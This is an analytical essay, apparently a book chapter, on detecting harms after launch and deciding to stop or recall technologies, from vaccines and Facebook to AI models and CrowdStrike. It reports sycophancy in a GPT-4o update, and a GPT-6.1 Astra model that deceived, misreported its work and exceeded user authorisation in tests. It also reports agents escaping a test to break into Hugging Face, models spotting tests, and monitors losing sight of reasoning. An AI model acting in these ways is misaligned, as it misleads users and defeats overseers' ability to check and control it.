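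Investigators found an increase when they narrowed the category. On 18 March, the European Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) again reported no increase in clots overall. But among vaccinated people under 50, the agency had 12 reports of this type of brain clot, when it would have expected 1.35 by chance. Investigators had chosen the category after seeing the first cases, which makes such a comparison look stronger than it is. Even so, chance would produce 12 cases less than once in ten million times. On 7 April, 68 days after authorisation, the agency concluded that a link was possible. By then it had reviewed 62 brain clots and 24 abdominal ones, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million vaccinated people, according to Europaudvalget's *Orienteringsbrev vedr. Covid-19-vaccinen fra AstraZeneca* (2021), a Danish parliamentary document.

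Countries that had given fewer doses noticed the brain clots before those that had given the most. By mid-March, Britain had identified four possible cases after 11 million doses. Norway had given only 132,488 first doses, and doctors there saw five severe cases within two weeks, as *Vaccine Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia* describes. Even at one of the highest published background rates, about 16 per million people a year, a group of that size would be expected to have about 0.08 cases in two weeks. Norway had given the vaccine mainly to health workers under 65, who were more vulnerable to the disorder than the older people Britain had vaccinated first. They were also healthy, so a fatal brain clot among them was shocking. A staged launch is more likely to reveal an unexpected harm if its first groups include people who rarely fall ill.

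A signal like this is easy to dismiss if a few weeks of reports are compared with a yearly rate. By early April, European databases contained 222 reports of brain and abdominal clots among 34 million vaccinated people, or 6.5 per million. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination* notes that this might still be within the normal range, which is 3 to 23 per million per year for the two kinds of clot combined. But most recipients had been vaccinated only weeks earlier, and the normal range for four weeks would be about 0.2 to 1.8 per million. The paper also warns that reports cannot be compared directly with true rates, because reporting is incomplete and differs between countries.

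Searching hospital records more thoroughly doesn't solve the problem if the definition of the harm is too broad. In *Risk of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID‐19 vaccination* (2022), Higgins, Andrews and colleagues had blood specialists review records from four English hospitals for the first three months of 2021. The specialists, who didn't know which patients had been vaccinated, found 170 with both a clot and low platelets, but 99 of them had not received a COVID-19 vaccine. The risk after AstraZeneca's vaccine was clearly higher only in people aged 18 to 39, and that result was based on five patients.

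Laboratory work made the disorder much easier to recognise. Researchers mixed blood serum from four suspected patients with normal platelets and a protein called platelet factor 4, and the platelets became strongly activated. Doctors could then test a patient for the disorder instead of relying on statistics. They also knew what pattern to look for, and six cases were enough for American authorities to pause Johnson & Johnson's similar vaccine that April.

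### When everyone is exposed

For both vaccines, investigators could compare recipients with people who had not yet been vaccinated. Suppose instead that a new app reaches a whole country in one week, and that the share of people with depression rises from 10% to 12% over the following year. With no group of people the app hadn't reached, investigators could not tell from this rise alone whether the app caused all, some or none of it.

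If the app had reached only half of the country's regions, researchers could subtract the change that happened without it:

effect = (change in regions with the app) − (change in regions without it)

If depression rose from 10% to 11.5% in the regions without the app, the app's effect would be 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 percentage points, a quarter of the total increase. After a simultaneous launch, every region has the app, so nobody can measure the 1.5-point rise that would have happened without it.

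Researchers can still make some comparisons when there is no unexposed group. Higgins and colleagues compared each patient's risk in the weeks after vaccination with the same patient's risk at other times. This works for harms that come soon after a single exposure, provided that people are exposed on different dates. For a slow harm from continuous use, there may be no unaffected period to compare with. Researchers can also compare heavy users of an app with light ones, but lonely people may use it more because they are already unhappy, so a difference between the groups wouldn't by itself show that the app caused harm.

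Facebook is one of the few mass technologies for which a good comparison group existed. It opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before admitting the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 American colleges with a national survey of students' health that had more than 430,000 responses from 2000 to 2008. It compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it.

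Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to what had been about the 53rd percentile of poor mental health. The estimated effect is about 22% as large as that of losing a job. Students were also more likely to report that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. Further evidence suggested that Facebook did harm by making students compare themselves unfavourably with others.

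Facebook generally reached more selective colleges earlier. If the mental health of their students was already getting worse faster, the method would count that difference as an effect of Facebook. The economists found no sign of such diverging trends before Facebook arrived, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The survey didn't record whether a student used Facebook, so the estimate is for the effect of having it on campus, including any effect on students who never joined. Students also reported their own symptoms, and Facebook may have made them more willing to admit to problems.

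A more serious limitation is that the result may not apply to today's social media. In 2004 and 2005, Facebook had no news feed, and students used it on computers, not smartphones. The study also can't measure the effects of ten years of use, because almost all colleges had Facebook within about two years, which left no comparison group.

Nobody planned Facebook's gradual spread as an experiment, and the study appeared 18 years after the first launch. An effect of this size could have been detected much sooner if someone had been measuring mental health and comparing the colleges at the time. A trial that assigned individual students at random would have needed about 2,200 in each group for an 80% chance of finding it. A trial of a social network has to assign whole colleges, which takes many more students, but Facebook had enough by the end of its first year.

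### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, before fully releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The test indicated that users liked the update.

In its second account of the episode, published on 2 May, OpenAI described what it had measured. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety tests concentrated on malicious users, with some checks of the model's answers about subjects such as suicide and health. The comparison between users measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, although the company had discussed it as a risk for some time.

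OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal when training the update. It believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company had therefore trained the model partly to win users' approval and then tested whether users approved, so a larger trial would only have made the reassuring result more precise. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but the company thinks the combination may have caused the problem.

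Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the fault. OpenAI gave more weight to its favourable numbers than to these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes users' complaints about the flattery. OpenAI watched user feedback and its own data over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday the company began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults. In its first account,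 on 29 April, OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up. Neither of OpenAI's accounts establishes whether its own data revealed the fault before users complained.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let testers' impressions block a release even if the numbers look good. The second change is probably more useful against unforeseen harms, because a sycophancy test can't detect other faults. But it will also delay some harmless updates. If testers feel uneasy about one update in five and only one in 50 has a serious fault, at least nine in ten of their warnings will be false. A warning could extend the first stage of the release instead of blocking it, while someone reads a sample of conversations to find out what the testers noticed.

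### What AI companies can see

In late 2026, a company that runs its own model can see far more of what users do than a drug maker can. It knows which version each person used and when, and can often search the conversations. This matters more as tests before release become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities may go undetected until after release. Companies also monitor the reasoning models write out before answering, but this is becoming less informative as models can do more without writing it down.

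No staff could read hundreds of millions of conversations, and most users would not want them to. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a partial solution. An AI model summarises each conversation without private details, a program groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups that include enough different users. Nobody has to choose the categories in advance, so the method can reveal uses that the company never expected. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts mass-producing spam. But the minimum group size that protects privacy also hides rare events, so analysts might never see a harm that has affected 15 people in a million.

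Automatic filters can look for rare events directly, but they produce many false alarms. Suppose one conversation in a million involves a certain serious harm, and a filter catches every such conversation but also flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Out of a billion conversations, it will flag 1,000 real cases and about a million false ones. Reviewers would have to read around 1,000 flagged conversations to find each real case.

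Even an accurate count doesn't show whether the product caused the harm. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. In the United States, about 5% of adults seriously consider suicide in any year, so a harmless chatbot with that many users would have many such conversations too. To learn whether ChatGPT makes suicide more or less likely, researchers would need to know what happened to these people afterwards and what happened to similar people who didn't use it. OpenAI doesn't have the medical records that show what happened to its users, and nobody has run a large enough trial that randomly assigns people to use a chatbot or not.

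Many other harms happen outside the product. A pupil who lets a chatbot do all the homework may seem satisfied in every conversation and then fail an exam. The victim of an AI-written scam may never have used a chatbot. Some business customers arrange for the AI company not to keep their data, often because it is sensitive. This protects patients and clients but makes monitoring weakest in some of the places where mistakes could do the most damage.

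For updates, companies can keep a comparison group by leaving a random 1% of users on the old version for several months. With 500 million users, that would be 5 million people. Suppose 500 of them would normally suffer some harm in a month. If the update doubled the rate, an equally large group on the new version would have about 1,000 cases, and the difference would be obvious. If it raised the rate by 10%, the new group would have about 550 cases, a difference that could be chance in one month but not if it lasted a year. The company would have to measure outcomes outside the chat, for example by asking volunteers in both groups to share information about their health or exam results. It would also have to move the 1% to the new version early if the old one had a dangerous security flaw.

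### Incident databases and open models

Public databases record some of the harms that companies miss or don't disclose. The AI Incident Database, started in 2020, contains more than a thousand incidents, mostly from news reports that volunteers submit and editors check. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in the news. Planners can use these databases to learn what can go wrong, for example by searching for failures of similar products.

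AI incident databases are much weaker than VAERS as a warning system. VAERS receives reports from doctors about individual patients, and monitors know roughly how many doses have been given. An incident database usually has no count of how many people used the system, so it can't give a rate. Journalists also tend to cover the first case of a new harm and lose interest by the hundredth, and harms in countries with little press coverage may never appear at all. The databases would also miss a slight decline in millions of people's reading skills, because it isn't an incident and no reporter could find it by interviewing one person. Bengio and colleagues note that even for well-documented misuse, such as fraud and fake sexual images, there is limited systematic data on how common and how severe it is. Laws in some places now require AI developers to report serious incidents, but developers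 can report only the incidents they find out about.

Openly released models are the hardest to monitor, because a copy on a user's own computer sends nothing back to the developer. The developer may know how many times people downloaded the files, but one download can serve one person or a million customers. Users can also alter the model or remove its safeguards. Companies that host open models can see some of this use, but each sees only its own customers.

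For these models, monitors have to start with the people harmed, as Lenz did when he asked mothers about thalidomide by name. Hospitals could ask patients with a first psychotic episode whether they had been using a chatbot, which one and for how long, and put the same questions to patients with unrelated illnesses. Fraud investigators and schools could do the same with their own cases. This would cover both open and closed models, and a few hundred hospitals with a shared questionnaire could begin before anyone knows which harm to expect. The answers would be most useful from places where many people still don't use AI, but there are fewer and fewer of those places.

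## Preparing the decision to stop

A warning protects people only if somebody acts on it, and for many of the 462 withdrawn medicines, acting took years. Time spent deciding uses up the intervention window, as slow detection does.

Suppose Launch B doubles its users every week, and monitors find a serious fault when it has reached 8 million people. If managers then spend two weeks working out who may stop the launch and what to tell customers, it will reach 32 million. They could have settled both questions beforehand. Preparing the decision means naming a person who can order a stop at any hour, and a deputy, and recording what evidence is enough, what customers should use instead and what would allow a restart. When a warning comes, managers then mainly have to judge how likely it is to be real.

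### How sure to be before stopping

Let p be the chance that the signal is real, H the harm that stopping now would avoid if it is, and S the cost of stopping needlessly. Stopping is the better choice if

p · H > (1 − p) · S, which means p > S / (H + S)

If H is 50 times S, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If the two are equal, it is 50%.

H includes only the harm that stopping now would prevent, compared with waiting for the next piece of evidence, not all the harm the product might do. If a million people a day start using a product that seriously injures one in 1,000, stopping now instead of in a week avoids 7,000 injuries. If everyone has already had a single dose that does all its damage at once, H is zero, however severe the harm.

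With a 2% threshold, about 49 out of 50 stops will be needless if every signal has just over a 2% chance of being real. The threshold is set this low because a justified stop prevents 50 times the loss, S, that a needless one causes. But this calculation leaves out the effect of false alarms on how people respond to later stops. Suppose each needless stop makes 5% of users ignore the next real one, and there is a 40% chance that a real danger will come later. The expected additional loss is 0.05 × 0.4 × 50S = S. This doubles the loss from each false alarm and raises the threshold to about 4%.

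Nobody knows H exactly, either. If it is equally likely to be 5, 50 or 500 times S, the average is 185 times S and the threshold falls to about 0.5%. Planners who used the middle value would set the threshold almost four times too high. But the low threshold comes almost entirely from the figure of 500, which is probably the hardest of the three to support. If someone can always imagine a larger disaster, the rule forbids everything, like the strict precautionary principle. One safeguard is to require some evidence for p that outsiders can examine, and to make the first stop a short pause, which keeps S low while investigators look for more evidence.

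The people who decide may also face the wrong incentives. A company bears most of S, in lost sales, while its customers bear most of H. A regulator may have the opposite bias, because the public sees the victims of a product the regulator left on sale but not the people who would have benefited from one it stopped. The conditions that a company writes down before the launch should therefore include rough values for H and S.

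### Ten days without the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration recommended that American doctors pause use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed brain clots together with low platelets 6 to 13 days after their dose, a combination doctors had also seen after AstraZeneca's vaccine. One had died and another was in critical condition. About 6.8 million Americans had received the vaccine.

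Six brain clots among so many people could have been a coincidence. At a high background rate of 16 per million people a year, about four would occur in any two weeks. The patients' low platelets made coincidence much less likely. The European cases did too, because both vaccines use a modified adenovirus.

Pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine seemed likely to do little harm, because it made up less than 5% of the doses Americans had received and the country had plenty of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. The announcement of the pause also warned doctors not to treat the clotting disorder with heparin, a blood thinner they often use for clots, because it could make this disorder worse.

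The CDC's outside advisers met the next day but put off a vote because they wanted more data. By their second meeting, on 23 April, investigators had confirmed 15 cases, all in women, and three deaths. CDC staff estimated that a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would prevent 297 hospital admissions and 6 deaths from COVID-19 and cause 7 cases of the clotting disorder. A million doses given to older women would prevent 394 deaths and cause one case. The advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, and the agencies lifted the pause that day, with a warning for younger women.

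The pause's effect on vaccination is disputed. Critics such as the statistician Nate Silver immediately predicted that it would frighten people away from every COVID-19 vaccine. Supporters replied that a visible response to six cases would show that the safety system worked. Average daily doses peaked at about 3.4 million around the time of the pause and fell to roughly 2 million a month later. However, about half of adults had received at least one dose by then, so fewer of the most willing people were left to vaccinate anyway. The pause began on the same day across the country, so there is no comparison group.

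Surveys suggest that the pause mostly damaged confidence in the paused vaccine itself. In a poll by KFF, a health research organisation, later that April, 46% of adults were confident that Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was safe, compared with 69% for Pfizer's. If confidence in a product doesn't return when the pause ends, S is larger than ten days' lost doses. But the safety concern was justified. The CDC recommended the other vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's in December 2021, and regulators restricted its use the following May.

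South Africa suspended the same vaccine on 13 April, although it had found no cases of its own. At the time it was vaccinating only health workers, and only with this vaccine, so it had no vaccine to give them until vaccinations resumed on 28 April. The evidence was the same as in the United States, but S was much higher. A country that copies another's decision to stop may therefore be making a mistake even if the first country was right.

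### Stopping before launch

Stopping causes the smallest loss before a launch, when no customer depends on the product and there is nothing to recall. If H is 50 and the loss from stopping is 1 before the launch but 10 afterwards, the threshold for stopping rises from 2% to 17%.

OpenAI made such a decision in September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported on 28 September that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that, in tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

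Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as more capable than its predecessor at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing. This improvement may be related to the fault, since a model that persists despite obstacles may also ignore limits set on it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the right balance was difficult to find.

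Withholding the model did customers little harm, because they could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. It probably harmed OpenAI more, since rivals could use the delay to catch up. The decision is therefore good evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up a planned launch for safety. But OpenAI set its own standard and judged its own model against it, so outsiders can't tell how different the results would have had to be to change the decision.

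Holding back a launch also protects only against harm from customers' use. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. OpenAI held back certain larger training runs for longer, restarting one on 28 August. Exposure to AI systems that can act on their own can start in the laboratory, so the decision to stop has to be ready before training or testing begins.

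A company can also withdraw a promise to stop. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it weakened this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that the world may become less safe if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue. Any company can make that argument when stopping would be expensive, which is another reason for a rule that binds all companies.

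### Who can order a stop

The company that runs a product can usually stop it fastest. Governments' powers over AI vary widely.

The European Union has the clearest power to stop a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make any promises the company offers there binding. The office has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, but it prefers to begin with informal talks about compliance, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Such talks suit a disagreement about paperwork, but in an emergency they would add to the response time. An EU order also covers only the EU market, so a worldwide product could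 stay on sale elsewhere.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, focuses on disclosure. It doesn't require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have required this. An analysis written for the California Assembly noted the difference in a July 2025 draft of SB 53, and it remained in the final law. New York's RAISE Act gives rulemaking and enforcement powers to the state's financial regulator, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

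Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. They have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). An auditor may find before an emergency that nobody at a company has the authority to stop a model. But the deadlines announced so far are for preparation, and don't cover how soon companies must report an incident or when they must stop a model.

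### How soon the authorities must know

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious incidents | Most duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
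| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it, for their most advanced general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious harm | In use, but voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, otherwise 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
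| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Two of the four sets of rules changed in 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The reporting deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73* didn't change, but they apply only to providers of high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before those dates. The Commission was due to publish guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025, but it released a draft (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) eight weeks after that date.

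New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The changes brought the law closer to California's but kept the much shorter 72-hour deadline, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

EU law already requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets deadlines in days. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign the code must also update their report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

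In every case, the time limit starts only when the company finds out about the incident. Under the code, it starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The limit therefore excludes the delay before harm appears and the time taken to detect it, and it may never start if the company doesn't look for harm.

The deadlines are also long compared with how fast software can spread. Slammer did most of its spreading in ten minutes. OpenAI replaced the flattering GPT-4o within five days, so a report on the fifteenth day would have come after the incident was over. Once Article 73 applies, a national authority will have seven days to act after it receives a report. With the 15 days allowed for the report, up to 22 days can pass between the company's discovery and the authority's response. A product that doubles its users every week grows about ninefold in that time.

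A company can't wait for a regulator to tell it to stop. Incident reports are more useful for harms that take months to develop, and for warning other companies that may have the same weakness. California's law limits their use as warnings. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and the versions sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). Secrecy can keep attackers from learning about a flaw, but a competitor whose model shares the flaw needs to know about it within hours.

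### Warnings between countries

Infectious disease has the best-established system for warning other countries. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, a government must assess an unusual outbreak within 48 hours and, if it could be an international emergency, notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of that assessment. The WHO can also ask governments about rumoured outbreaks, and its director-general can declare an international emergency after consulting a committee of experts. No comparable treaty covers AI incidents.

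The system performed poorly in COVID-19. On 31 December 2019, the WHO picked up a public notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and on 1 January it asked China for information. China replied on 3 January, although the regulations allow 24 hours for a first answer. The expert committee met on 22 and 23 January but was divided. The WHO did not declare an emergency until 30 January, when it knew of 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.

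An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 concluded that the WHO could have declared the emergency at least a week earlier. It was more critical of most governments, which waited through February to see whether the virus would spread at home. The panel called this a lost month. These governments had received the warning but had not decided in advance how to respond to it. Estimates for the early epidemic in many countries suggest that cases doubled every three to five days. At that rate, a month's delay means between 64 and 1,000 times as many infections.

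Countries also have a reason not to report. In November 2021, South African scientists reported the Omicron variant within days of identifying it, and dozens of governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa. A government that expects such treatment may prefer to wait for more evidence. Companies similarly fear lawsuits and lost customers. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that under the EU's code of practice, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may make companies more willing to report to regulators, but it won't stop customers from leaving.

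Amendments to the health regulations came into force on 19 September 2025. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. Negotiators had also discussed an earlier, lower level of alert but left it out. The new level comes after the existing one, so it would not have made the first alarm in January 2020 any earlier. The WHO still can't enter a country to investigate without that country's permission. The United States rejected the amendments and left the WHO in January 2026, so the system now has less reach than it had in 2020.

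### Exercises and plans for AI emergencies

Rehearsals such as Cloudflare's drill can reveal that a plan doesn't work before anyone needs it. Published exercises for emergencies caused by AI itself are still rare, and most are tabletop discussions.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held two such exercises in 2024 with AI companies and other parts of the government. They led to a playbook in January 2025 that sets out what information companies can share with CISA when somebody attacks an AI system, and how to share it. The playbook deals much less with who should switch a system off.

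*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025) describes an exercise in which the research organisation RAND had participants play senior American officials during a wave of cyberattacks of uncertain origin. Their response depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign state, criminals or an AI system that had escaped control. An attack continues while officials work out who is behind it, so planners could prepare measures that make sense whoever is responsible, such as disconnecting the affected hospitals and power stations.

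*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies. Players often raced to build more powerful systems, which made the simulated world less stable. This suggests that a plan to stop may fail because each side is afraid to stop first. But players risk nothing, and a game's design influences what happens in it, so the sessions are better for finding weak points in such a plan than for predicting how often leaders would refuse to stop.

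Even a realistic exercise helps only if somebody acts on its findings. In 2016 the British government rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans were insufficient. Britain's COVID-19 inquiry heard that the government had fully carried out only 8 of the 22 recommendations by June 2020. The inquiry also found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic by concentrating on flu.

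China has gone further than most countries in treating AI as a possible cause of national emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, as Zhang and colleagues describe. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI, which divide incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. China's separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require much faster reporting than the American and European AI laws. For the more serious incidents, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report and most other network operators have four.

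A shared severity scale can save time if each level has an action attached, because officials who agree on the level don't have to debate the response. Zhang and colleagues still consider China's preparations underdeveloped. Existing rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require AI companies to test for catastrophic dangers and commit in advance to specific safety measures if a model crosses a threshold. They don't report any large-scale test of the guidelines, so it is hard to know how well the four phases would work under pressure.

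Experts elsewhere also see a gap. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research to rank ways of making AI systems more secure. Plans and playbooks for responding to incidents ranked third for cost-effectiveness, and sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but playbooks are cheap compared with most other items on the list.

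### Did prepared countries do better in COVID-19?

The pandemic was an unplanned test of whether preparation can be measured. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. Both went on to have far more Covid-19 deaths per person than many countries with much lower scores, and several early studies found that high-scoring countries had done no better than others, or had done worse.

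A larger study in *The Lancet* in 2022 compared infections and deaths in 177 countries. It found no meaningful link between the index and either the infection rate or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. If trust caused this difference, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of infections.

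Defenders of the index objected that such comparisons can be unfair to rich countries, which have older populations and count their dead more completely. Suppose nearly all deaths are among people over 65, who make up 20% of the population in Country X and 4% in Country Y. If X has 2,000 deaths per million people and Y has 1,000, X looks worse, even though it lost 1% of its older people and Y lost 2.5%.

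In 2023, Ledesma and colleagues repeated the comparison in *BMJ Global Health*, correcting for both problems. They used excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) and adjusted for each country's age structure. Countries with higher scores then tended to have lower excess mortality, although the United States still did much worse than expected from its score.

The reanalysis makes a good case that the early studies were misleading, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Some of the people who wrote it had helped create the index. Many poorer countries don't register most deaths, so their excess deaths are estimated with statistical models. The *Lancet* study had also adjusted for age when it compared deaths among infected people, so age alone can't explain why their results differ. Richer countries have higher scores and better hospitals, which makes it hard to tell how much their preparations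 helped.

A country can score well on an index of this kind and still be slow to test for a new virus, as the United States was in 2020. It ranked first in the index for detecting outbreaks early. In February the CDC sent out test kits that didn't work properly, and many university and hospital laboratories that could have made their own tests needed federal authorisation to use them. The Food and Drug Administration relaxed that requirement on 29 February, after the virus had been spreading in the country for weeks.

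## Stopping, repairing and recalling a technology already in use everywhere

After a decision to stop a technology, someone still has to reach the copies in use. Even a halt that ends all new exposure may leave existing damage unrepaired. The difference between stopping and repairing is clear in software failures, because companies record them to the minute.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows computers a file describing new attack techniques to look for, and at 05:27 it withdrew the file, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes the file crashed about 8.5 million machines, including computers at airlines and hospitals. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike outage underscores software testing dilemmas*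 cites Microsoft's estimate that this was under 1% of the world's Windows devices. CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online* cites an insurance firm's estimate that the 500 largest American companies would lose more than $5 billion from the outage.

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that Falcon expected 20 inputs and the file provided 21. The mismatch made Falcon read memory outside its permitted area, and Windows shuts down when a program running that deep in the operating system makes such an error. Because the file was stored on disk, the computer loaded it again after restarting and crashed again, which Silicon UK's *CrowdStrike CEO* describes as a reboot loop.

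Withdrawing the file therefore protected only computers that had not yet received it. An affected computer usually crashed before it could download a corrected version, so at first somebody had to start it in a repair mode and delete the file by hand. Automated repairs became available on 22 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

Repairs by hand take time in proportion to the number of broken machines:

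days = n · m / (w · h)

Here n is the number of machines, m the hours each repair takes, w the number of technicians and h the hours they work each day. If a repair takes 15 minutes, 50,000 technicians working ten hours a day need more than four days to repair 8.5 million machines. If the file had gone to only 1% of those machines first, the same technicians could have repaired them in about half an hour, provided they were in the right places. Recovery takes longer after a simultaneous launch because more machines need repair while the number of technicians stays the same.

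By 24 July, the number of Falcon programs online on Windows was more than 97% of its usual level, and by 29 July it was about 99%. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was close to complete by 29 July. But both percentages include machines that never crashed. If a third of all the machines had crashed, the less than 3% still missing on 24 July would have been less than 9% of those that crashed.

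CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, so many had reason to think they were protected from a bad update. But the faulty file was a different kind of update that skipped those stages and went to customers running version 7.11 or later, even if they had chosen to stay behind. The company trusted the file because it had passed an automatic check, which had a bug, and because four earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble. The file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, or Windows machines that were offline during the 78 minutes it was being distributed.

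CrowdStrike has since corrected the input error and added more tests. It now sends files of this type to successive groups of computers before general release, and gives customers more control over when they receive them. The staged release is probably the most useful change, because a crash on loading would show in the first group within minutes, whatever its cause. Those computers would still need repairs, but there would be far fewer of them.

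### What a halt can reach

How far a halt reaches depends mostly on where the copies are and who controls them.

| Technology | What the maker can stop quickly | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service, such as a chatbot | All use, by switching off or replacing the version on its own computers | What users have already done, learned or copied |
| Installed software | New downloads, and copies that accept automatic updates | Computers that are broken, offline or too old for the update |
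| Physical product | Production and most sales | Items that people have already used or built into something else |
| Openly released AI model | Downloads from websites that cooperate | Copies already downloaded, and models that others have made from them |
| Anything that copies itself | Further releases | The copies that existing copies make |

Physical recalls can take more than a decade. The American recall of Takata airbags, which could explode and throw metal at drivers, covers about 67 million airbags. Owners had to bring in each car for repair, and replacement parts were short for years. Ten years after the large recalls began, millions of the airbags were still in cars.

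An openly released AI model is harder to recall than an airbag. The developer has no list of who has the model, and anyone who has it can make perfect copies at almost no cost. Releasing a corrected model doesn't remove existing copies of the old one, and anyone who wants the dangerous version has a reason to keep it.

Halting 90% of the copies of a faulty product usually prevents about 90% of the remaining harm. If the halt is aimed at something that copies itself, though, the 10% it misses can multiply and replace the copies that were stopped.

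### Worms and gene drives

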